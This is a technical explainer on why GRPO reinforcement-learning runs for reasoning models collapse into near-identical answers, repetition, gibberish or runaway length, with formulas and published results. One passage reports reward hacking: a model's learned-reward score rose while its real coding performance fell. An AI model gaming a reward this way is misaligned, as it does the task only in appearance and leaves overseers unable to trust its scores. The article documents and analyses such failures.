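# Collapse into repetition, gibberish or runaway length when reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning

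## How GRPO training works and what a collapsed run looks like

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out lengthy working before it gives an answer. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier (a program or a second model) determines which attempts earn reward, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because a script can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests.

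Much of the openly documented work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close relative such as RLOO or REINFORCE. A run is one complete training of a model from a given start, configuration and random seed. Many runs improve for thousands of steps, but others collapse partway through, meaning that output quality or reward falls severely. The model begins to loop on a phrase, emits strings of unrelated tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or gives almost the same answer each time it is sampled, and earlier gains can vanish.

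### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero first drew wide attention to strange output from this kind of training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model of 671 billion parameters with GRPO for 10,400 steps, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They rewarded only correct final answers and keeping to a simple format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

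The working behind those answers was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek's model card for the R1 models also lists "endless repetition" as a problem. The paper discusses repetition mainly as a problem in handling a finished model. Guo and colleagues filtered R1-Zero's outputs for repetition before using them to train its successor, DeepSeek-R1. They also found that long-output reasoning models repeat themselves more under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The model card recommends a sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of token is) between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition and incoherence.

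R1-Zero's run did not collapse, since its accuracy kept climbing. Reasoning text that mixes languages or reads oddly is not a collapse if it still leads to correct answers as often as before, because the model's reward has not fallen and it can still do the task.

The language mixing shows how text can drift when the reward ignores some feature of it. Guo and colleagues found that language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning in a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. When they added a reward for the share of words in the target language, consistency held steady, but coding scores were slightly worse.

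In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong applied plain GRPO to the open model Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30 points on AIME. DeepSeek's run from the same base model had reached 47. The team blamed the lower score on falling randomness, noisy rewards and unstable training, and suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details.

### One training step

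At the start of each GRPO step, the training software freezes a copy of the current policy (the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses). It then uses this copy to sample a group of responses, called rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. R1-Zero's training used 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200 and 65,536 tokens after that.

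The verifier then scores every rollout. For mathematics, Guo and colleagues gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The next task is to turn these scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as its baseline. GRPO drops the second network and takes the group average instead:

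$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers with reward 1 and six wrong ones with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. Rewards of 1 and −1, which *DAPO* uses, would give the same advantages, since the formula removes the offset and the scale.

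The rarer an outcome is within its group, the larger the magnitude of its advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38; if seven are correct, the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy's improvement on that prompt. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *AgentMath* (2025) does.

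Finally, the software updates the weights one or more times before sampling again. The DeepSeekMath run made one update per round of sampling. R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512, one per update, so by the last mini-batch the policy was 15 updates ahead of the copy that had generated the responses. The number of updates between the two is called staleness.

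### The objective

The quantity that each update tries to increase, in the token-level form of *DeepSeekMath*, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\big(m_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

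Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the frozen copy that samples the responses. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts $q$ and the groups of responses sampled for them. Response $o_i$ is $|o_i|$ tokens long, $o_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The term $m_{i,t}$ is what one token contributes before the KL penalty, and $L_i$ averages the contributions over all the tokens of response $i$. Every token in a response has the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The importance ratio is $\rho_{i,t}$, the clipping range is $\varepsilon$, and the KL penalty is $D_{i,t}$, with weight $\beta$.

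Dividing by $|o_i|$ gives each response equal weight regardless of length, which the DAPO team later changed. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* instead uses one ratio for the whole response and does not divide by length.

The importance ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the frozen copy sampled it. At the first update after sampling, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. Later the ratios spread out, and clipping limits how much these changes can improve the objective. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, and a correct response has advantage +1.73. If a token's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.39, its ratio is 1.3, above the ceiling of 1.2. The minimum in the objective is then the clipped term, $1.2 \times 1.73$, which doesn't depend on the weights and so contributes no gradient. In a wrong response, the clipped term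 stops lowering a token's probability once the token's ratio has fallen below 0.8.

Clipping does not limit the update when a token in a wrong response has become *more* probable since sampling. If the ratio is 1.5, for example, the unclipped term is $1.5 \times -0.58 = -0.87$ and the clipped term is −0.69, so the minimum is the unclipped term. A very large ratio therefore produces a very large correction.

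Developers disagree on how tight the range should be. For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which puts the ceiling at 11 and the floor at −9. The floor has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. They found that a low $\varepsilon$ blocks the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, and warned that a high one may make training unstable.

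The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood at the start. GRPO estimates the distance token by token:

$$D_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \ln x_{i,t} - 1$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the probability that the reference model gives the token, divided by the probability that the current policy gives it.

The KL estimate for a token is zero when the policy and the reference model give it the same probability. If the reference gives a token probability 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the estimate is $0.5 + 0.693 - 1 = 0.193$.

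PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses get a larger total penalty. Guo and colleagues point out that this may limit response length as a side effect. GRPO puts the penalty in the objective and averages it over each response, so it doesn't discourage length in this way.

In practice, researchers have reduced the penalty and often removed it. Its weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run and 0.001 for R1-Zero. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* removed the penalty altogether, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leave it out.

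### Entropy

Token entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. If the candidate tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. Four equally likely candidates give $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If one candidate has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and 11.5 when the policy chooses uniformly among 100,000 tokens. Training logs usually show the average over all token positions in a batch.

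Small changes in entropy near zero have large effects because a response is a long chain of choices. If the most likely token has probability 0.97 at every position in a 200-token answer, the chance of sampling it every time is about 0.2%, so two samples will almost always differ somewhere. At a probability of 0.999, the chance is 82%, and about two pairs of samples in three will be identical. A fall in entropy that goes this far is called entropy collapse. The opposite failure, in which next-token choices approach pure chance, is called entropy explosion.

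### The symptoms and the signals

Besides reward and entropy, engineers can track the average response length, the truncation rate (the share of responses cut off at the maximum length), the KL divergence from the reference model, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the change computed from a batch). Manning's textbook chapter *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* includes advantages and entropy among the things to track beyond reward and accuracy, and warns that training can become unstable even when the code is correct.

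The table shows how these signals tend to change with each symptom. The columns for KL divergence and gradient norm, and the whole row on abrupt shortening, are deductions from the objective, not measurements from collapsed runs.

| Symptom | Reward | Entropy | Length | Truncation rate | KL divergence | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical answers | Levels off, often without falling | Falls towards zero | No fixed direction | Little change | Rises | Shrinks as more groups agree |
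| Repetition | Falls if the loop prevents an answer | Low inside the loop; the average can go either way | Rises | Rises | Rises | No fixed direction |
| Gibberish | Falls steeply | Rises steeply | Usually rises | Usually rises | Rises steeply | Likely to jump, then shrinks if whole groups fail |
| Runaway length | Stalls, or falls as answers hit the limit | Can rise | Rises to the limit | Rises | Rises | Noisier |
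| Abrupt shortening | Falls on problems that need working | No fixed direction | Drops | Falls towards zero | Rises quickly | Likely to jump |

Near-identical answers are the easiest symptom to miss because the text can be fluent and correct. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy dropped quickly and the responses within some groups became almost the same. Identical responses earn identical rewards, so their advantages are zero, as in the worked example. The model then has nothing to learn from them, and training stalls before the output looks broken.

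A repeating response copies a word, sentence or block of working over and over. Once a passage has recurred several times, the next token is usually close to certain, so entropy inside the loop is low, but average entropy across the batch may not fall. *DAPO* reports finding repetitive words and gibberish together in the longest samples from a run where entropy and length were both climbing. Engineers therefore can't detect looping from an entropy curve alone and have to read the samples or count repeated phrases.

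Gibberish is text without usable meaning. It tends to run long because a response ends when the model samples a special stop token, which is unlikely when tokens are chosen almost at random. If the policy chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, it would pick the stop token once in 100,000 draws on average, and about four responses in five would reach the 20,480-token limit that the DAPO team used. Real cases are less extreme. Temperature also matters, because a policy that writes sensibly at one temperature can produce gibberish at a higher one. Guo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 after higher values led to incoherent text.

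Response length is harder to interpret, because developers often want it to grow. R1-Zero's responses went from hundreds of tokens to thousands while its accuracy improved, and both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Runaway length is growth that brings no further accuracy. The truncation rate helps to distinguish it from useful growth, but truncation also distorts the reward. *DAPO* describes an initial setup that penalised every truncated response, including those with sound reasoning that was cut off by the length limit.

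The reverse failure is abrupt shortening, in which the model suddenly answers in a few words or skips its working. Two of the signals then look healthy, because responses take little compute to generate and almost none reach the length limit. DeepSeek's model card describes a similar but milder problem in the finished R1 models, which leave the thinking block empty on certain queries and can perform worse as a result.

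A run that has collapsed completely may also be unable to recover. If every response in every group fails, all the advantages are zero, and only a KL penalty, if the developers have kept one, still pulls the policy back towards coherent text. The gradient norm can therefore be small in both a stable run and a collapsed one. KL divergence can also mislead, because it drops to zero each time the developers replace the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, even though the policy itself has not changed.

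Researchers who need to date a collapse precisely tend to use reward. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the verifier's average reward on training rollouts, with validation accuracy as corroboration. This definition is easy to apply across many runs, but it misses a policy whose answers have become nearly identical while its reward stays steady. Whether a run counts as collapsed also depends on how long researchers watch it, and Song and colleagues caution that a long stretch of rising reward does not prove a run stable.

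A reward curve can also mislead because of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. For example, when Guo and colleagues trained a model using rewards from a learned model of helpfulness, the rewards kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

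## Why the model's answers become nearly identical

The ordinary GRPO update can cause entropy collapse even when the code has no bugs and the verifier works correctly. Suppose a model usually starts geometry problems by setting up coordinates, and this works fairly well. Most of its correct answers will start that way, so training makes that opening more likely. The next group of rollouts will contain fewer alternatives, and the model can't earn reward for an alternative it never samples.

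Entropy can fall quickly. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems released by the DAPO team. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Average token entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on practical lessons from training a search agent, reports a slower fall, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

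### From likely tokens to groups that agree

At each position a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, worked out how a single sampled token changes these logits. Where clipping does not intervene, the gradient of the GRPO objective with respect to the logit $z_v$ of token $v$ is approximately

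$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v} \approx \begin{cases} \rho\,(1-\pi(v))\,\hat{A} & \text{if } v \text{ is the sampled token} \\ -\rho\,\pi(v)\,\hat{A} & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the importance ratio, $\pi(v)$ is the token's current probability and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the response. In a correct answer, the update raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers all the others. In a wrong answer, it does the reverse.

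A policy that gives a token a probability of 0.9 samples it nine times in ten, so that token gets most of the upward and downward pushes at its position. These pushes would roughly cancel if right and wrong answers used the token equally often, since the advantages in a group sum to zero. The token's probability rises when it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, as one would expect with a fairly competent model. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, generally gave its correct answers a higher probability per token than its incorrect ones. After GRPO training, both probabilities had risen and the gap had shrunk, so the model's confidence was higher but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

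As the policy improves and narrows, all the rollouts in a group more often earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that eight independent rollouts all earn the same reward is 0.8%. At 90% accuracy the chance is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept growing during training. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full. This keeps the gradient from shrinking, but it can't bring back alternatives that the policy no longer samples.

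More updates per batch of rollouts also lowered entropy. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs ended at an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Smaller and less varied training sets also tended to reduce entropy, although a model trained on 616 problems scored about as well on the tests as one trained on all 17,000.

### The covariance account

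Cui, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw the same early drop across many runs that did nothing to control entropy, and derived a formula for it. For a small update, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$. Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely get the largest increases, and it rises when unlikely tokens get them. In a simple policy-gradient update, $\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(v)$ is the average advantage of responses that continue with $v$.

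If a position has two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, its entropy is 0.50. In this example, responses that continue with the likely token have an average advantage of +0.25, and the others have −1. With $\eta = 1$, far larger than any real step, the update adds 0.2 to the likely token's logit and subtracts 0.2 from the other's. The likely token's probability rises to 0.86 and the entropy falls to 0.41. The covariance is 0.089, so the formula correctly predicts the 0.089 fall in entropy. If the unlikely token had led to the better responses, with advantages of +1 against −0.25, its probability would have risen to 0.27 and the entropy to 0.58.

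Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain why entropy kept falling. They also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ on test problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Performance rises as entropy falls, but by less and less, and it can't exceed $b - a$, its value at zero entropy. If $a$ were 10 and $b$ were 60, for example, a fall in entropy from 1 to 0.5 would raise accuracy from 32.8% to 43.5%, while a fall from 0.5 to 0 would raise it only to 50%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy improves by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left to lose.

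The curve was fitted to runs in which nobody intervened. Entropy falls and accuracy rises during such runs, so the curve can't establish that accuracy rises only if entropy falls. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that favours randomness, and strengthening it whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, finishing at 34.0% against 31.4% for plain GRPO, which shows that a policy can improve without a lasting fall in entropy.

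Researchers also disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy changes. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Cui and colleagues assumed the same entropy for every question in a batch, which is rarely true. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the covariance estimate had a correlation of only 0.03 with the actual entropy change, compared with 0.42 for their own formula. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 when they computed the covariance over the whole vocabulary and compared saved checkpoints. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things. The covariance relation seems to hold over longer stretches of training, but the version that Hao and colleagues tested predicts the change at single steps poorly.

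The formula of Hao and colleagues sorts tokens into four cases:

| | In a correct answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A token is "likely" here if its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is 0.61 in the two-token example. Collapse happens when the updates that lower entropy keep outweighing those that raise it. Xu and colleagues estimated the net effect on entropy at each step of their GRPO run. It was strongly negative for the first 50 steps and close to zero afterwards, which matches the entropy curve.

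### Clipping and Clip-Higher

*DAPO* attributes part of the fall to clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token in a correct answer that started at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising to 0.999. The same rule applies to both tokens but restricts only the unlikely one. *DAPO* reports that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

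The limit resets after each round of sampling, so an unlikely token's probability can still rise over several rounds. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 13 rounds if the probability grows by 20% in each. But if 16 rollouts reach the same position, the chance that at least one of them samples a token with probability 0.01 there is about 15%, so the token won't be sampled in most rounds.

The DAPO team's fix, Clip-Higher, keeps the lower clipping limit at 0.2 and raises the upper limit to 0.28. The token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 in a round. This increased entropy in their run and made the samples more varied. They didn't widen the lower limit because that would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

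Later measurements support the argument. Xu and colleagues found that updates to tokens stopped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while updates to tokens stopped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes to the same conclusion by theory and experiment. (The "clip-high" of that title means the upper limit itself, which Clip-Higher loosens.) Jin and colleagues varied both limits in GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch:

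| Range below | Range above | Final entropy | Mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Clip-Higher had by far the largest effect on entropy, leaving it thirty times as high as the default did. Mean accuracy was one percentage point lower, but Pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 samples, rose from 71.3% to 73.8%.

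Clipping can't be the root cause of the collapse. Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with a single update per batch, so clipping never occurred, and entropy fell almost exactly as before. Clip-Higher has no effect in that setting because there is no clipping to loosen. It also sets no target for entropy, which can therefore rise unchecked. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that Clip-Higher prevents the collapse but not a later stall in performance, and warns of the opposite failure, entropy explosion.

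### Holding back the rewarded tokens

If reinforcing likely tokens in correct answers causes entropy to fall, training without correct answers should prevent it. Jin and colleagues tested this with GRPO on the same model and data. Entropy ended at 0.015, the lowest of any run they report, when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with entropy collapsing rapidly when they trained on correct answers alone and staying high when they trained on wrong answers alone.

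In the runs by Jin and colleagues, mean accuracy was 42.3% when training used only positive-advantage tokens and 42.7% when it used only negative-advantage tokens, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, which uses both. Their method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, also uses both but multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. One version raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in the second half of training, and another raises it epoch by epoch. The most successful version adjusts $\lambda$ at every step, raising it by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 and lowering it by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2.

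That version ended at an entropy of 0.187, close to its target. Its mean accuracy in mathematics was 45.7%, the highest of the methods compared, and its Pass@64 was 73.2%. On two other benchmarks, one for coding and one for following instructions, mean accuracy was 19.4%, down from 21.1% with plain GRPO. The gain in mathematics was less than a percentage point, so the experiment is stronger evidence that reweighting controls entropy than that it improves the model.

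Other methods pick out individual tokens. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which blocks the updates to some tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to such tokens. STEER, from Hao and colleagues, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and shrinks the updates that would raise or lower it most, by up to 30%. Xu and colleagues instead balance the updates that lower entropy against those that raise it. If the former add up to 3 units in a batch and the latter to 1, their method multiplies the former by 0.5 and the latter by 1.5, so that both total 1.5. They report more stable training and better final scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

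Several teams have tested some of these methods against GRPO. The results of Cui and colleagues come from *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl. The teams used different benchmarks, so the mean accuracies below (in per cent) are comparable only within a column.

| Method | verl, Qwen2.5-7B | verl, Qwen2.5-32B | Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
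|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 44.4 | 43.5 |
| STEER | – | – | 48.6 | – |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, entropy target | – | – | – | 45.7 |

The teams that invented the methods report the largest gains. KL-Cov raised the 32B model's score by 6.4 points in its developers' own test, but in two outside tests it raised the score by 0.2 points and lowered it by 1.5. Model size may explain some of the difference, since both outside tests used a 7B model already specialised in mathematics. A control experiment by Jin and colleagues also casts doubt on how much the choice of token matters. They cancelled the updates to a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens and got a mean accuracy of 44.9%, about the same as with Clip-Cov.

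Some attempts to raise entropy have backfired. One approach gives larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues point out that these tokens also undergo the largest entropy changes, so a larger advantage speeds up whatever entropy change is already under way. In their runs, once entropy began to decline, it fell faster with this approach than with plain GRPO.

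### One answer to every question: the choices13k case

A model's answers can become nearly identical across all problems, as well as within each one. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how people choose between two gambles. They used choices13k, a large collection of such problems with the share of people who picked each option. For each problem, the model wrote 12 responses, each with its reasoning and a predicted share. The main reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and true shares.

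With the original GRPO algorithm, every response became the same. For every problem, the model computed the expected value of both gambles and then predicted a 50% share for each option. A 50% split is the most common result in the human data, which may be why the model defaulted to it.

Zhu and colleagues first tried changing the reward. They replaced absolute error with squared error, then with a cross-entropy loss, and added bonuses for diverse predictions, but the collapse continued. It stopped when they calculated the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The final model's mean squared error on new problems was 0.015, down from 0.069 before training.

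They argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to problems on which the responses barely differ. Suppose 71% of people chose option B, and eleven responses predict 50% while one predicts 71%. The rewards are 0.79 and 1.00, and subtracting the mean gives the better response an advantage of +0.19. On another problem, exactly half chose B, and eleven responses predict 50% while one predicts 51%. The 51% response is off by one point and gets an advantage of −0.009. After the division, the two advantages become +3.3 and −3.3, so the update punishes a trivial departure from 50% as strongly as it rewards a large and useful one. Because so many problems are near an even split, training could easily settle on predicting 50% everywhere.

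The evidence is persuasive, but it may not isolate the effect of the normalisation, because the objective that worked also leaves out GRPO's division by response length. A control run also shows that a constant answer can have another cause. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human shares with random numbers and trained without the normalisation, the model again predicted 50% every time, and its reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages. The random numbers contained no pattern to learn, and 50% is the best constant guess for shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.

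### Whether low entropy is a useful warning

Yu and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in most work on entropy collapse, that a fall in average entropy is a sign of trouble. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems with GRPO and five other algorithms, and found that the algorithms' ranking by final accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. With GTPO, a variant of GRPO, entropy was almost zero a quarter of the way through training. The 7B model still improved from 36.0% before training to 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, close to the 71.8% it reached with GRPO. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest mean accuracy.

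Jin and colleagues had already found a weak and inconsistent relation between entropy and mean accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024, about zero on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Lower entropy went with better coding scores even though the training data contained only mathematics.

Average entropy can mislead because it mixes right and wrong answers. At the end of all 12 runs by Yu and colleagues, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones. When only answers to the same questions were compared, the difference was clear in ten of the 12 runs. If wrong answers have an entropy of 0.4 and right ones 0.2, a model's average falls from 0.34 at 30% accuracy to 0.24 at 80% accuracy. That is a drop of almost a third, only because the model makes fewer mistakes.

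Even among correct answers, some narrowing is harmless. If the model always words the same proof in the same way, it has lost nothing of mathematical value. Yu and colleagues argue that the harmful kind is the loss of distinct correct strategies, and they measure it with an effective number of strategies:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q_z \ln q_z\Big)$$

where $q_z$ is the share of valid correct answers that use strategy $z$. Three strategies with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% count as 2.8 strategies. If training shifts the shares to 90%, 8% and 2%, the effective number falls to 1.5. Every trained model that they could assess had lost some of this breadth, and kept between 84% and nearly 100% of its starting value.

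Such a loss may not show up in average accuracy. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, which gives it a 99.7% chance of solving each one within 16 attempts. After training, it solves one problem every time and the other 2% of the time. Its average accuracy has risen from 30% to 51%, but its average chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts has dropped to 64%.

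Something like this happened in the GTPO runs, which had the lowest entropy early on, kept the fewest strategies at both model sizes and had the worst Pass@64 on MATH500. The 7B model's Pass@64 fell from 94.8% before training to 89.6% after it. Across the algorithms, models that kept more strategies tended to have higher Pass@64, but there were only five or six models at each size. Yu and colleagues used one random seed and one model family, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. Their results weaken the case for using entropy to predict accuracy, but entropy close to zero could still be a sign of lost breadth.

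Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern in other models. They trained three small models with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. With 16 or 32 attempts, the trained model did worse than its starting point in 15 of 18 comparisons. They also tried evolution strategies, which change the weights at random and move towards the changes that earn more reward. On average, this method improved results for both one attempt and many, and entropy changed little in the run where they tracked it. Its single-attempt gains were smaller than GRPO's. Training on a verifier's reward therefore does not always narrow a model's answers, but avoiding the narrowing may mean giving up some single-attempt accuracy.

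Keeping entropy up does not protect a run from other kinds of collapse. When Yu and colleagues trained the 7B model with Clip-Cov, a method for preventing entropy collapse, accuracy on a sample of MATH500 problems fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses ran to the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every response then failed, most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on. Yu and colleagues recommend interpreting entropy together with the spread of rewards, response length and whether responses finish properly.

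## Why responses grow without limit, repeat themselves or shrink

The usual reward for a mathematics problem depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 500 tokens of working as after 15,000. Responses can still grow uncontrollably during training. One cause is GRPO's objective, which divides the loss on each response by its length. Developers can make the problem worse by the way they handle responses that hit the length limit, or by using rewards meant to keep answers short.

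### Why long wrong answers get a weaker penalty

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a penalty of 0.00058 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long.

The difference affects whether the model learns to stop. If both answers are wrong and the shorter one ends at the thousandth token while the longer one continues, the update pushes ten times as hard against ending there as against continuing. The objective therefore favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the tokens of a short answer get the larger upward push, so the objective favours shorter ones.

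Liu and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They argue that it explains part of the growth in response length that other researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. They also found the same division by response length in five open implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

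Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The objective that ended the choices13k collapse made both changes too. Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each algorithm on competition problems. At first, length rose with reward in both runs. It kept rising under GRPO after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the test benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the change to the length division alone.

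Two other papers support parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning method F-ISFT produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and finds the same accuracy trends with GRPO and the unbiased variant. The bias seems to affect the length of answers more than their accuracy.

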